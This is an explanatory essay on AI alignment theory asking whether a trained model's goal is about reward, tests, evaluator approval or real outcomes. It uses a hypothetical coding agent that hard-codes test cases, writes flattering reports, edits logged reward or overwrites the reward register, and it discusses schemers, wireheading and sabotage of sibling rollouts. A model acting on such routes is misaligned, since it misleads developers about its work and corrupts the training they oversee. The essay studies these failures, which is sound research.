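# What a Trained Model's Goal Is About: The Range from Reward Signal to Real-World Outcome

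## How training scores a model, and what a goal can be about

The goal referent of an AI model is the thing its goal is about. A model that writes software might aim to write programs that work for their users, to pass the tests that come with a task, to please whoever reviews the work, or to raise the number that the training program stores afterwards. During training, a model that achieves one of these aims usually achieves the others too, so good performance does not show which one it has come to pursue. When the tests are faulty, a reviewer is easy to fool, or the model can reach the file that holds its score, it may be able to achieve one aim without the others, and what it does then depends on the referent. The possible referents are better treated as a graded range, from the reward signal to outcomes in the world, though discussions in AI safety often divide models into those that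 seek reward and those that seek something else.

### Reinforcement learning for a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text, a stage called pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage doesn't require example answers for the model to copy.

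The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, describes the procedure. The model receives a prompt *x* that states a task, a codebase, and an isolated machine to work on. It then takes actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and draws each from a probability distribution π that depends on the weights θ, the prompt and everything that has happened so far. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Cursor samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, scores them, and updates the weights. In the basic version of this method, rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets an "advantage"

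*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average reward of the group),

and the algorithm moves θ in the direction of the sum over rollouts of *A*ᵢ · ∇ log π(actions in rollout *i*).

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the successful attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the failed ones −0.5. Every action in a successful attempt becomes slightly more probable, including the pointless ones, whose effects average out only over many rollouts. The actions that share a reward make up an episode, the span over which training directly pushes the model to do well, though it isn't always obvious where an episode ends.

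The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The procedure does not require the model to receive the reward as input or to represent that a reward exists.

### A coding agent with two graders

A grader is any process that scores a model's output. For coding tasks, the usual grader is a test suite, a program that runs the new code and checks its behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Qwen, a Chinese developer, builds such graders in bulk. An automated pipeline takes a real bug fix from the code-hosting site GitHub, restores the software to its broken state, and keeps the tests that came with the fix. A script then returns pass or fail, which is the reward. The pipeline confirms that the script fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one.

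Some tests still fail sound solutions because the expected output contains a typographical error. Other solutions pass without solving the problem because the model has looked up the original fix online or altered the tests. When the Qwen Team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor for such behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks that its model "resolved" by shortcuts fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent.

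Tests cannot grade prose, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how evaluators would rate an output. Many training systems use both tests and reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and, for other tasks, a reward model that estimates how likely each response is to be judged better than a fixed reference.

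Now take a coding agent whose task is to repair a billing program that charges some customers twice. It edits the code and then writes a short report for the developer. Its reward is

*R* = *T* + 0.5 *S*,

where *T* is 1 if the test suite passes and 0 if it fails, and *S* is a reward model's score for the report, between 0 and 1. Real formulas vary: among the designs that Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, survey is one that counts the learned score only once the code has passed its tests.

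In one rollout, the agent fixes the bug and admits in its report that it could not check one payment provider. The tests pass, the reward model gives the cautious report 0.6, and the total is 1.3. In another rollout, the agent writes special cases for the inputs in the tests and reports complete success. The tests also pass, the confident report scores 0.9, and the total is 1.45. Training reinforces the second rollout more, although its code still charges customers twice. The intended outcome, the real result the developers wanted, was correct bills.

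The score does not explain why the agent took the shortcut. The agent may have understood "the task" as making the tests pass, or it may have wanted a reviewer's good opinion or the score itself. Deciding between these explanations requires an account of what it means for a model to have a goal.

### What it means to say that a model has a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that one can ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a number by measuring how much better one can predict a system's choices if one assumes that it optimises some quantity, at whatever level of competence fits best, than if one guesses at random.

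In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, at even odds. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting cheese-seeking model assigns its moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice.

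Suppose a lamp always hangs above the cheese. The hypothesis that the mouse seeks the lamp then scores the same 0.19 as the hypothesis that it seeks the cheese, and telling them apart requires moving the lamp, not observing longer under the same conditions. So the useful sense of "goal" is a compact prediction of what a system will choose in *new* situations, above all those where things that used to coincide no longer do.

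Such predictions can work surprisingly well, at least in small systems. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and most on two in succession. They then offered the agents pairs drawn from 24 objects, many of them unfamiliar. They gave each object one score *s* per agent, and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as σ(*s*_A − *s*_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73 percent of the time. So 24 scores could summarise most of an agent's preferences across all 276 pairs, though nothing in the training had required consistency about unfamiliar objects. Preferences from the first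 stage of training also persisted through the second, which is relevant to language models because developers train them in several stages.

A rival tradition in philosophy, going back to Jerry Fodor, holds that prediction is not enough and that a goal must be represented inside the system. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of such representations. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the current position) in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The output of these heads encodes the model's next step, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, before the model begins to write it. When the researchers copied that signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. This is good evidence for explicit sub-goals, but it doesn't show what the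 larger goal is about, because a model could represent "check for palindromes" whether it was working to satisfy the user, pass the tests or raise the score.

That larger goal is harder to infer from behaviour in language models than in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an observer can safely assume a dog wants food and safety, and can work out its beliefs from there, but that nobody has an agreed list of drives for a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal optimally and that the experimenter can design the environments.

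### Why reward need not be the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal does not imply that a trained model wants reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, if a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the computations active in the robot at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button causes updates, but it has never been reinforced for pursuing the button, so it has no evident reason to seize it.

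One reply is that training selects for models that earn high reward, and should therefore produce models that seek it. Turner answered that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. If the robot's target is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours seeking reward. Evolution, similarly, selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Turner's answer refutes the claim that reward *must* become the goal, but it doesn't show that reward is an unlikely goal, since training favours seeking reward too.

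*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but earns little reward there because it acts as if it were optimising something other than what the training rewarded. The agent might have learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level, and further experiments favoured the first explanation.

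Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level. So the remedy, where there is one, is to train on cases where the candidate goals lead to different behavior.

For some candidates, developers cannot construct such cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that learns to answer questions from feedback on its answers. An honest model that reports what it believes can do well, but so can a dishonest one that works out what the evaluator would mark as correct and says that. The two give the same answers wherever the evaluator judges correctly, and Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that depends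 only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest model, even with flawless feedback. The billing agent's report is an example, since the developers can reward only what they can check. The theorem does not establish how often the dishonest model will result.

Turner has since revised part of the 2022 argument, which held that an agent early in training has no concept of reward and so has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In *2025 Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner concedes that this fails for language models, which already know from pretraining what reward is. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.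 A billing agent with that preference would rather double-charge customers and be recorded as passing than bill them correctly and be recorded as failing. Researchers have begun to measure movement toward such reward-seeking, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured its grader's preferences as training went on.

### Carlsmith's four classes

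Carlsmith (2023) gives the most influential classification of the goals a trained model could have in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced models will fake good behaviour during training. He imagines a training process that rewards a model for collecting gold coins.

- A *training saint* wants gold coins. It pursues the "specified goal", meaning whatever the process rewards as long as nobody tampers with the process.
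- A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* wants something that merely coincided with gold coins in training, such as gold things in general. Offer it gold cupcakes that are easier to get, and it goes for the cupcakes and loses reward.
- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* values some part of the reward process for its own sake. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who works for a good performance review, where the saint is an engineer who simply tries to build the right widget.
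- A *schemer* also aims at high reward, but as a means of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods. He also treats reward-seeking as a substantive hypothesis that the structure of reinforcement learning does not settle. Still, he finds it natural to give extra weight to goals close to reward, because training can expose and penalise a goal like curiosity by creating situations in which curiosity does not lead to reward.

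The classes are clear enough in the gold-coin example, but the billing agent is harder to classify because its class depends on where the reward process begins. If the test suite is part of that process, the specified goal is something like working software, and an agent that aims to pass the tests is a reward-seeker. If the process starts only after the tests have run, passing them is the specified goal, and the same agent is a saint. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty and doubts that any single specified goal would hold up under close scrutiny.

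He also notes that reward-seekers may behave very differently from one another, depending on which part of the process they care about. One might manipulate sensor readings, another the judgments of human raters or a reward model, and another the numbers in a database. (He draws finer distinctions too, such as between a reward process that can change and one that cannot.) For the billing agent, the three kinds of manipulation would be falsifying the test results, writing a report tailored to score well with the reward model, and searching for the stored score. Each requires different access and calls for different safeguards. An agent that tailors its report may have more in common with an over-eager employee than with an agent that searches the database for its score.

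Readers of Turner's follow-up essay ran into the same problem. One commented that models like o3 seem to want to "solve the task", where "task" means something closer to reward than to what people intended, since it includes tampering with test code. But the same reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. Another suggested mapping the causal chain from a model's actions to its reward and asking which point on the chain the model aims for.

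## The possible objects of a goal, from the intended outcome to the stored reward

The billing agent's goal could be about any of several things between its edits and the update to its weights. The edits change a program, and the program charges customers. A test suite runs the program, a reward model scores the report, and the training system logs the total and computes an update from it. The developer's written request and the reviewer's opinion are also candidates, which makes eight in all.

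### Eight referents for one coding agent

A model whose goal is that *users are served well* fixes the double charge because customers are losing money. If the bug had been live for three months, this model would also bring up refunds, since fixing the program doesn't repay customers who have already been charged twice. A model whose goal is *working code* would stop once the program billed correctly.

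A model that wants working code would act differently from one that wants to carry out *the task as written* when the instructions are wrong. For example, the developer's ticket might say to delete any second charge for the same amount on the same day. Some customers do buy the same thing twice in a day, so the first model would depart from the ticket or ask about it, while the second would implement the rule.

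Any tests the developer supplies with the ticket are part of the task description. The tests that determine *T* may be different ones that the developers keep hidden. Suppose the agent finds the hidden tests in a neighbouring directory, and one has a typo and expects a charge of $10.50 where the ticket's rule gives $10.05. A model that pursues the task as written returns $10.05 and fails the test. A model whose goal is that *the tests pass* adds a special case that returns $10.50.

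A reviewer who saw that special case would probably object, so a model whose goal is *evaluator approval* has a reason to avoid it or hide it, depending on how closely it expects the reviewer to look. The reviewer's reaction doesn't matter to a model whose only goal is for the tests to pass.

The reviewer is a person, and the reward model only predicts such a person's ratings, sometimes badly. For example, it might give higher marks to any report that ends in a long checklist. If so, a model whose goal is a high *reward-model score* adds a checklist even though the reviewer would find it tiresome, while a model whose goal is the reviewer's approval leaves it out.

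The last two candidates are stored numbers. Suppose the training system uses the total *R* for the update and also writes a copy to a log file for developers to monitor. If the agent can write to that file, a model whose goal is *the reward in the log file* changes 1.4 to 100. This doesn't help a model whose goal is a high score from the reward model, because that score has already been given. It also doesn't help a model whose goal is a high value for *the reward used in the update*, because editing the copy doesn't change the reward register, the stored number that the training algorithm uses. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a model with this last goal would use a bug that let it overwrite the register, even if the tests failed and the logged reward was low.

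One could divide the range more finely. Redwood Research separates the reward for a whole episode from the "return" on a single action, which is the sum of the rewards from that action onward, with later rewards discounted. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode, and in that case a model that seeks either would behave the same way. Redwood Research also expects that the boundaries between such goals will be blurry in practice, and that real models won't have clear-cut versions of any of them.

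### Why ordinary training does not separate them

On an ordinary task, the ticket is right, the tests are sound, the reviewer and the reward model agree, and the agent cannot write to the log or the register. Suppose the agent can either repair the bug and describe the repair accurately, for a reward of 1.4, or leave the bug in place and admit that it failed, for 0.3. The repair is the better choice under all eight goals. Even a model whose only goal is to raise the value in the register can do so only by passing the tests and writing a report that scores well, so it does the same work as a model whose goal concerns the customers.

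Bayes' rule shows how little such behaviour reveals. To compare two hypotheses about the agent's goal, an observer starts with some odds between them and, for each action, multiplies the odds by

P(action | first goal) / P(action | second goal).

If the repair has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, even ten thousand rollouts don't change the odds between them. With the mistyped test, however, a model pursuing the task as written might add the special case with probability 0.05, and a model whose goal is to pass the tests might add it with probability 0.95. Observing one special case would then multiply the odds in favor of the second goal by 19.

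That observation still doesn't show whether the agent wants the tests to pass or the register to be high, because an agent with either goal would produce the special case. Telling the two goals apart requires a different situation, such as one in which the agent could raise the register while the tests failed. An experiment can only distinguish between hypotheses that predict different results, so the fact that a model gamed the tests is weaker evidence about its goal than it sounds.

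Carlsmith accepts that the parts of the reward process are tightly correlated in training, so he usually treats them together as "reward on the episode". A learning agent may face a similar ambiguity when it tries to work out what people want from it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, point out that an agent that receives a large reward may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, a conclusion that no observation can refute.

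### The distality problem

Philosophers of mind have long argued over a similar case. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The signal in its visual system that triggers this might represent a fly, something small, dark and moving, or a certain pattern on the retina.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories that explain what a signal is about by the function of the signal, or of the system that makes or uses it. That function is usually what natural selection favoured the signal or system for doing. This alone does not settle what the frog's signal is about. The frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, and it detected them through patterns on its retina, so the food, the moving things and the retinal patterns all played a part in the selection of the mechanism.

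Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates two problems that the example combines. The distality problem is how a signal can be about an object out in the world rather than something nearer, such as the retina. The "vertical" problem is which of a given object's properties the signal represents, for instance being food or being small and dark. Both arise for the billing agent. The vertical problem applies to "works correctly" and "passes these tests", which are two properties of one program, and the distality problem applies to the test result, the score and the register, which are successive links in a chain. The agent's chain runs in the opposite direction from the frog's, since the fly causes the frog's signal, whereas the agent's actions cause the test result and the reward.

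The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an answer to the distality problem in 1986. Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or sound, and can learn to detect it by smell. On Dretske's account, the rat's internal signal is about the snake, because the snake is the only thing that stays the same across these cases. The signal isn't about the sight of the snake, since the sound also sets it off, and it isn't about a fixed list of sensations, since the rat can learn new ones.

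This answer implies that a simple creature with one inborn way of detecting something has no signal that is definitely about the distant object, which Dretske accepted at the time. Barry Loewer further objected that learning stops at death, so every animal ends up with a complete list of sensations, and its signal could have been about "this sight, or that sound, or that smell" all along. Garson replies that what a signal means depends on the function of the mechanism behind it. That function is to respond to whatever sensations the rat's learning recruits, and no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to one particular rat's list.

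Dretske's idea suggests probing a trained model by varying the route and seeing what stays constant. Suppose developers grade one coding task with tests, another with a human reviewer and a third by counting customers' complaints. A goal about the test suite no longer explains good performance on all three. A goal about working code does, but so does a goal about reward, because every task ends in an update. Loewer's list is another possible explanation, since the model might want passing tests on one kind of task and approval on another. Using different graders therefore makes some of the middle referents less plausible as a single goal, but it does not distinguish the intended outcome from the register.

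Frogs' signals are closer to beliefs than to goals, but Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns a desire. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the content of a state depends on what made it useful to its bearers' ancestors, so the state that sends a kimu uphill represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it represents red. As a test, he imagines someone putting up a red flag where the snorf have gathered, and says the kimu would happily walk in among them.

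Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. But if a goal is a compact prediction of what a system will choose in new situations, the flag case shows that the kimu want red. Similarly, reward may explain why a trained model's goal survived training even if the goal is not about reward.

### Where the reward process begins

Carlsmith's reward process starts with sensor data, his term for information collected about the model's behaviour. An evaluation turns this data into a reward, which the training system stores and uses to update the weights. His starting point comes from Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022), which separates four things that people had called "wireheading".

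In specification gaming, the agent arranges the world so that the reward function gives a high value in a way its designers didn't intend, as when the billing agent writes special cases for the tests. Tampering with the function's inputs means giving it the inputs it would receive if the task had been done correctly. For example, the agent might swap the program's real output for a file of correct bills just before the tests read it. Tampering with the function itself means changing how it computes the reward, such as by editing the test script so that it always returns "pass". Gao uses the word wireheading only for direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the reward register.

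According to Gao, an agent that games its specification cares about the real world in the wrong way, while an agent that engages in any of the three kinds of tampering doesn't care about the real world. This contrast is a little too simple, because a register is itself hardware in the real world, and a model's goal could in principle be for the register to hold a large number even after someone had disconnected it from training.

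Readers of Gao's post disagreed about whether the three kinds of tampering are one problem. One argued that a single design would prevent them all. Under this design, a cleaning robot judges its plans by whether its world model predicts rubbish lying around, so it would not smash its camera, because the rubbish would still be there. Another replied that this depends on what the robot's values are about, and that they could still favour a plan to tamper. The reply seems right, because the design protects a robot whose goal is already about rubbish.

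*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that the remedy for gaming is a reward that better captures the intent of the task, whereas the remedy for wireheading is a system in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it. An agent may be able to gain that control without breaking into anything. If the developers had the billing agent grade its own report, for example, it could set *S* by giving itself full marks.

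Carlsmith admits that the boundary between the reward process and the thing it rewards is blurry, partly because some systems have no clear sensors. The billing agent, for example, has no camera. Its nearest equivalent is the program that runs the repaired code and records the output, though the reward process could also be said to start when that output is first compared with an expected value. Carlsmith places the start at some vague point where observation or evaluation has evidently begun.

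Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, suggested replacing the gold coins in Carlsmith's example with human approval. Carlsmith was wary of this because he thought the more natural counterpart of the coins was whatever people are approving *of*, such as helpfulness or honesty. A model that wants approval is therefore a training saint if approval replaces the coins, and a reward-seeker if helpfulness does. If we say only that the model wants a reviewer's approval, we can predict what it will do without settling this dispute.

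### Actual or conditional, fixed or changeable, concrete or platonic

Even "the model wants reward" leaves much about the goal unspecified. Carlsmith draws three further distinctions, which apply to any goal about some part of the reward process.

A model's goal might be the reward it actually receives, or the reward it would receive if the developers scored the episode. Suppose they score one episode in ten, and an unscored episode gets no reward. The model can do its best work, for a reward of 1.4 if scored, or spend part of its effort on making its episode more likely to be scored, which raises the chance to one in two but lowers the reward if scored to 1.0. A model pursuing actual reward tries to get its episode scored, because that gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, compared with 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14 for doing its best work. A model pursuing the conditional reward does its best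 work, because 1.4 is greater than 1.0 and the chance of being scored doesn't affect its choice.

Training tends to discourage trying to get picked, because any such rollout that the developers score gets 1.0 while others get 1.4. Carlsmith therefore suggests that goals that lead a model to accept a lower score in this way may be less likely. The argument does not apply when a model can get picked without lowering its score.

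The second distinction is whether the standard the model aims to meet can change over time. A model trained in 2023 might want its behaviour to score well by the 2023 reward process (a *fixed* goal) or by whatever process is in use at the time (a *changeable* goal). Suppose the developers replace the billing agent's reward model with one that gives lower scores to overconfident reports. An agent with the fixed goal keeps writing confident reports, while one with the changeable goal becomes more cautious. If the agent with the changeable goal foresees the replacement, it also has a motive to influence which reward model the developers choose.

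So a fixed goal gives a model less reason to interfere. But Carlsmith thinks such a goal is less likely to arise, because a model that still follows last year's standard loses reward under this year's, and training corrects it. This happens only if training continues after the change, on tasks where the old and new standards reward different behavior.

Carlsmith himself calls the third distinction hazy. A *concrete* reward process is one that physically takes place, such as this reward model running on this report. A *platonic* one is more abstract, such as what some hypothetical group of evaluators would think. A fixed goal becomes platonic once the old process is no longer used. In 2024 nobody runs the 2023 process, but the model still cares what that process would have returned. Suppose the billing agent learns that nobody will read or score its report. An agent that cares about a concrete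 judgment then has nothing to gain from the report, but one with a platonic goal still wants to write a report that a reviewer would have approved.

A model that wants a high output from a concrete process has a clear incentive to intervene in that process. It is harder to predict what a model with a platonic goal would do, and Carlsmith does not regard such a goal as safe, since it might still give the model reasons to seek power. The model's behaviour depends heavily on the hypothetical evaluators. If they know everything about the program and want what the developers want, seeking their approval is nearly the same as seeking working code. But if they share the real evaluators' blind spots, the model has reason to try to deceive them, even though they don't exist. Carlsmith finds the subject very messy and would rather see data on how reward-focused models generalise than more speculation.

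### When the goal is right and the belief is wrong

Training can change what a model believes as well as what it wants. Suppose the billing agent wants to serve the developer and encounters the test that mistakenly expects $10.50. In some rollouts it gives the correct $10.05, fails the test, and loses a full point of reward. In others it hard-codes $10.50, and the update strengthens whatever led it to do so. That could be a desire for the tests to pass or a belief that the developer wants $10.50 hard-coded, since either would produce the same code and earn the same reward.

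If the developers convince it that the test is mistaken and that they don't want hard-coded values, an agent that acted on a false belief will remove the special case, but one that wants the tests to pass has no reason to unless it expects someone to check. The agent's report might also help distinguish the two, since an agent that thinks the developers asked for the special case has no obvious motive to conceal it. A sentence in the prompt may be enough to correct a false belief, but an agent that wants the tests to pass needs further training or a better grader.

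Training can also teach a model to ignore the correction. If prompts forbade hard-coding but hard-coding still earned more reward, the model may learn that developers don't mean what they write. Similarly, if candid reports score 0.6 and confident ones score 0.9, it may learn that users would rather not hear about shortcuts. At the extreme, the model believes that the user wants whatever earns reward, no matter what the user says. It would then act like a reward-seeker wherever it could tell what the grader favoured. A purely predictive notion of goals would hardly distinguish this model from a reward-seeker. Someone who agrees with Fodor that a goal must be represented inside the system could still say that the model is trying to serve the user but is badly mistaken about how.

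Carlsmith reports Hubinger's comparison for goals that depend on a belief in this way. In it, Jesus simply values what God values, whereas Martin Luther values doing whatever the Bible says. If Luther misread the Bible, he could do the wrong thing without any change in his goal. Carlsmith doubts that there is a clear difference between valuing a thing directly and valuing it through such a pointer, since people also use concepts to pick out what they value. The billing agent's case doesn't need so sharp a distinction, only that the agent's idea of what the user wants can be wrong and that evidence can still change it.

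It is unclear how far such a belief could extend. An agent could easily believe that a developer who wrote a test wants it to pass. The agent would find it much harder to believe that the developer also wants it to overwrite the reward register, because that fits poorly with what a language model has read about developers. A well-meaning but mistaken agent would therefore probably be more like one that wants the tests to pass than one that wants a large number in the register.

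## Ordering goals by causal distance from the reward

The candidates for the billing agent's goal lie at different points on the causal chain from its edits to the update to its weights, so one way to order them is by their position on that chain. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, draw the chain as a graph and use it to analyze which goals training would tend to preserve. Several familiar kinds of model have a definite place on the graph, but because the graph branches, some pairs of goals can't be ordered this way.

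### Patterns, influence and selection

The basic unit of the behavioral selection model is a *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI that affects what the AI does. The billing agent might have one that makes it more likely to write a special case when a test expects a value that looks wrong. A pattern's *influence* is how much the agent's actions depend on it. Training *selects* a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

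As an illustration, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest removing the pattern, perhaps by setting some weights to zero, and measuring how far the action probabilities move:

influence = KL(actions without the pattern ‖ actions with it).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the agent writes the special case 10 percent of the time without the pattern and 30 percent of the time with it. The influence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.12. If training raises the rate with the pattern to 90 percent and doesn't change the rate without it, the influence rises to about 1.76. Mallen and Shlegeris offer this only as a sketch, because zeroing some weights may not isolate anything meaningful.

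Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations behind well-rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to gain influence. This is the model's first component, and the graph is mainly a tool for working it out. The second component covers everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as what the AI learned in pretraining.

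Some patterns are *motivations*. A motivation to get X, or an "X-seeker", favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to X. X can be very small, such as a closing bracket after every opening one. Like Dennett's account of goals, this definition can be used to predict behaviour without assuming anything about what the network represents internally. It is loose enough to fit any behaviour, because one can always posit a separate motivation for each situation, aimed at the action the AI takes there. Mallen and Shlegeris count this as an advantage, since habits and far-reaching goals then fit in one framework. However, attributing a motivation to an AI helps predict its behaviour only if one also assumes that the same motivation operates in many situations.

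### A graph for the billing agent

Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. The billing agent's reward formula is nearly the same. In the graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second.

The billing agent's graph begins with the agent's actions. Its edits determine the program's behaviour, which determines the test result *T*. Its report determines the reward model's score *S*. Arrows from *T* and *S* meet at the reward, *R* = *T* + 0.5 *S*, which the training algorithm uses in the update. An arrow leads from *R* to the pattern's influence in deployment, when the developers put the model to work inside or outside the company. Further arrows lead from there to the deployed model's effects over the following years.

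One reader of the essay thought that labelling that node "I have influence through deployment" already assumed an AI that wants power. Mallen replied that the phrase refers only to a pattern's effect on behaviour. For example, a habit of closing brackets has influence in deployment if it causes the deployed model to close its brackets.

Causes of the reward are upstream of it, and its effects are downstream. The simplest way to measure a goal's distance from the reward is to count the arrows between *R* and what the goal is about. The test result is one step upstream, and the program's behaviour is two. Influence in deployment is one step downstream, and power that the model gains through being deployed is two.

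### What the reward screens off

The reward has a special place in this graph because, in the basic version, every path from the agent's actions to selection runs through it. Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines (1991), in *Causal inference*, define the relevant idea, *screening off*. If A causes C only through a set of variables B, then A and C are statistically independent once B is fixed:

P(C | A, B) = P(C | B).

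The billing agent might repair the bug in one rollout and write special cases for the tests in another. If its reports both score 0.6, both rollouts receive a reward of 1.3. With a group average of 1.1, both have an advantage of +0.2, so the algorithm gives their actions the same weight. Only the first program charges customers correctly, but once the reward is fixed, that difference has no further effect on selection.

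B can be a set of several variables, and it has to be for goals upstream of the reward. *T* and *S* together screen off the agent's actions from the reward, but the test result alone doesn't, because a passing rollout can still earn anything from 1.0 to 1.5 depending on the report. An agent that cares only about the tests has no reason to put effort into its report, whereas one that cares about both *T* and *S* in the right proportion can behave exactly like an agent that wants reward.

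Reward screens off the rest only if the agent can't affect selection in any other way, and that condition may not hold. Under the group-average method, a reward of 1.3 gives an advantage of +0.2 when the average is 1.1 and −0.1 when it is 1.4. An agent that could sabotage the other attempts at its task would therefore gain influence without raising its own reward. Redwood Research lists a model that wants to outscore its sibling attempts as one possible result of such training.

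Developers also examine a model before they release it. Two versions of the billing agent might both average a reward of 1.4 in training, but a reviewer who tries them on bugs held out of training might find that one special-cases its tests and send it back for more training. The two versions would then have different influence in deployment despite earning the same reward. Once the graph includes this review, it has a path from the agent's behaviour to selection that bypasses the reward, so the reward no longer screens off everything upstream.

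Philosophers of biology have disagreed about how much a screening-off relation explains. Robert Brandon argued that when natural selection acts on organisms, the phenotype (an organism's observable traits) screens off the genotype from reproductive success. Given the traits, the genes make no further difference to the number of offspring. Christopher Hitchcock questioned whether it follows that differences in traits, rather than in genes, should explain why some organisms reproduce more. Brandon defended the inference in *Discussion* (1997).

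Even if Brandon is right, this would only establish what selection acts on. As with the kimu's taste for red, we still couldn't infer what the selected thing is about.

### Where each kind of model belongs

The goals furthest upstream of the reward are about the agent's own actions, such as a rule to add a special case whenever a test looks mistyped. Goals about the program, the test result and the reward model's score are a little nearer to the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call a mixture of such goals a *kludge*. The goals in a kludge needn't all be active at once. For example, an agent might always want to pass faulty tests, but this affects its behaviour only on tasks that have them.

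A reward-seeker's goal is *R* itself or something causally very close to it. Redwood Research also uses the term for a model whose goal is the score the reward model would assign, which is one step upstream of *R*.

The *influence-seeker* is one step downstream. It chooses actions by how much they will cause its own motivation to keep shaping behaviour. As long as reward is the only route to influence, it behaves like a reward-seeker. Their behaviour differs when a model can gain influence by giving up reward. If the developers truthfully offer high reward for bad behaviour to see which models accept, a reward-seeker takes the offer, but an influence-seeker declines because it expects the developers to train away any motivation that leads a model to accept.

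Reward-seekers and influence-seekers can also differ inside ordinary training. Many algorithms limit how far a single update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20 percent, so beyond some point extra reward brings no extra influence. Suppose a reward above 2 has no more effect than a reward of 2, and a model can choose between a guaranteed 1.5 and an even chance of 4 or nothing. A reward-seeker takes the gamble because its expected reward is 2. An influence-seeker prefers the guaranteed 1.5 because the gamble is worth only 1 when rewards are capped at 2. Reward still screens off everything upstream in this example, but maximising expected reward is not the best way to be selected. Redwood Research points out this effect of the limit, and thinks training might equally well produce a model that still wants reward but cares little about very large amounts of it.

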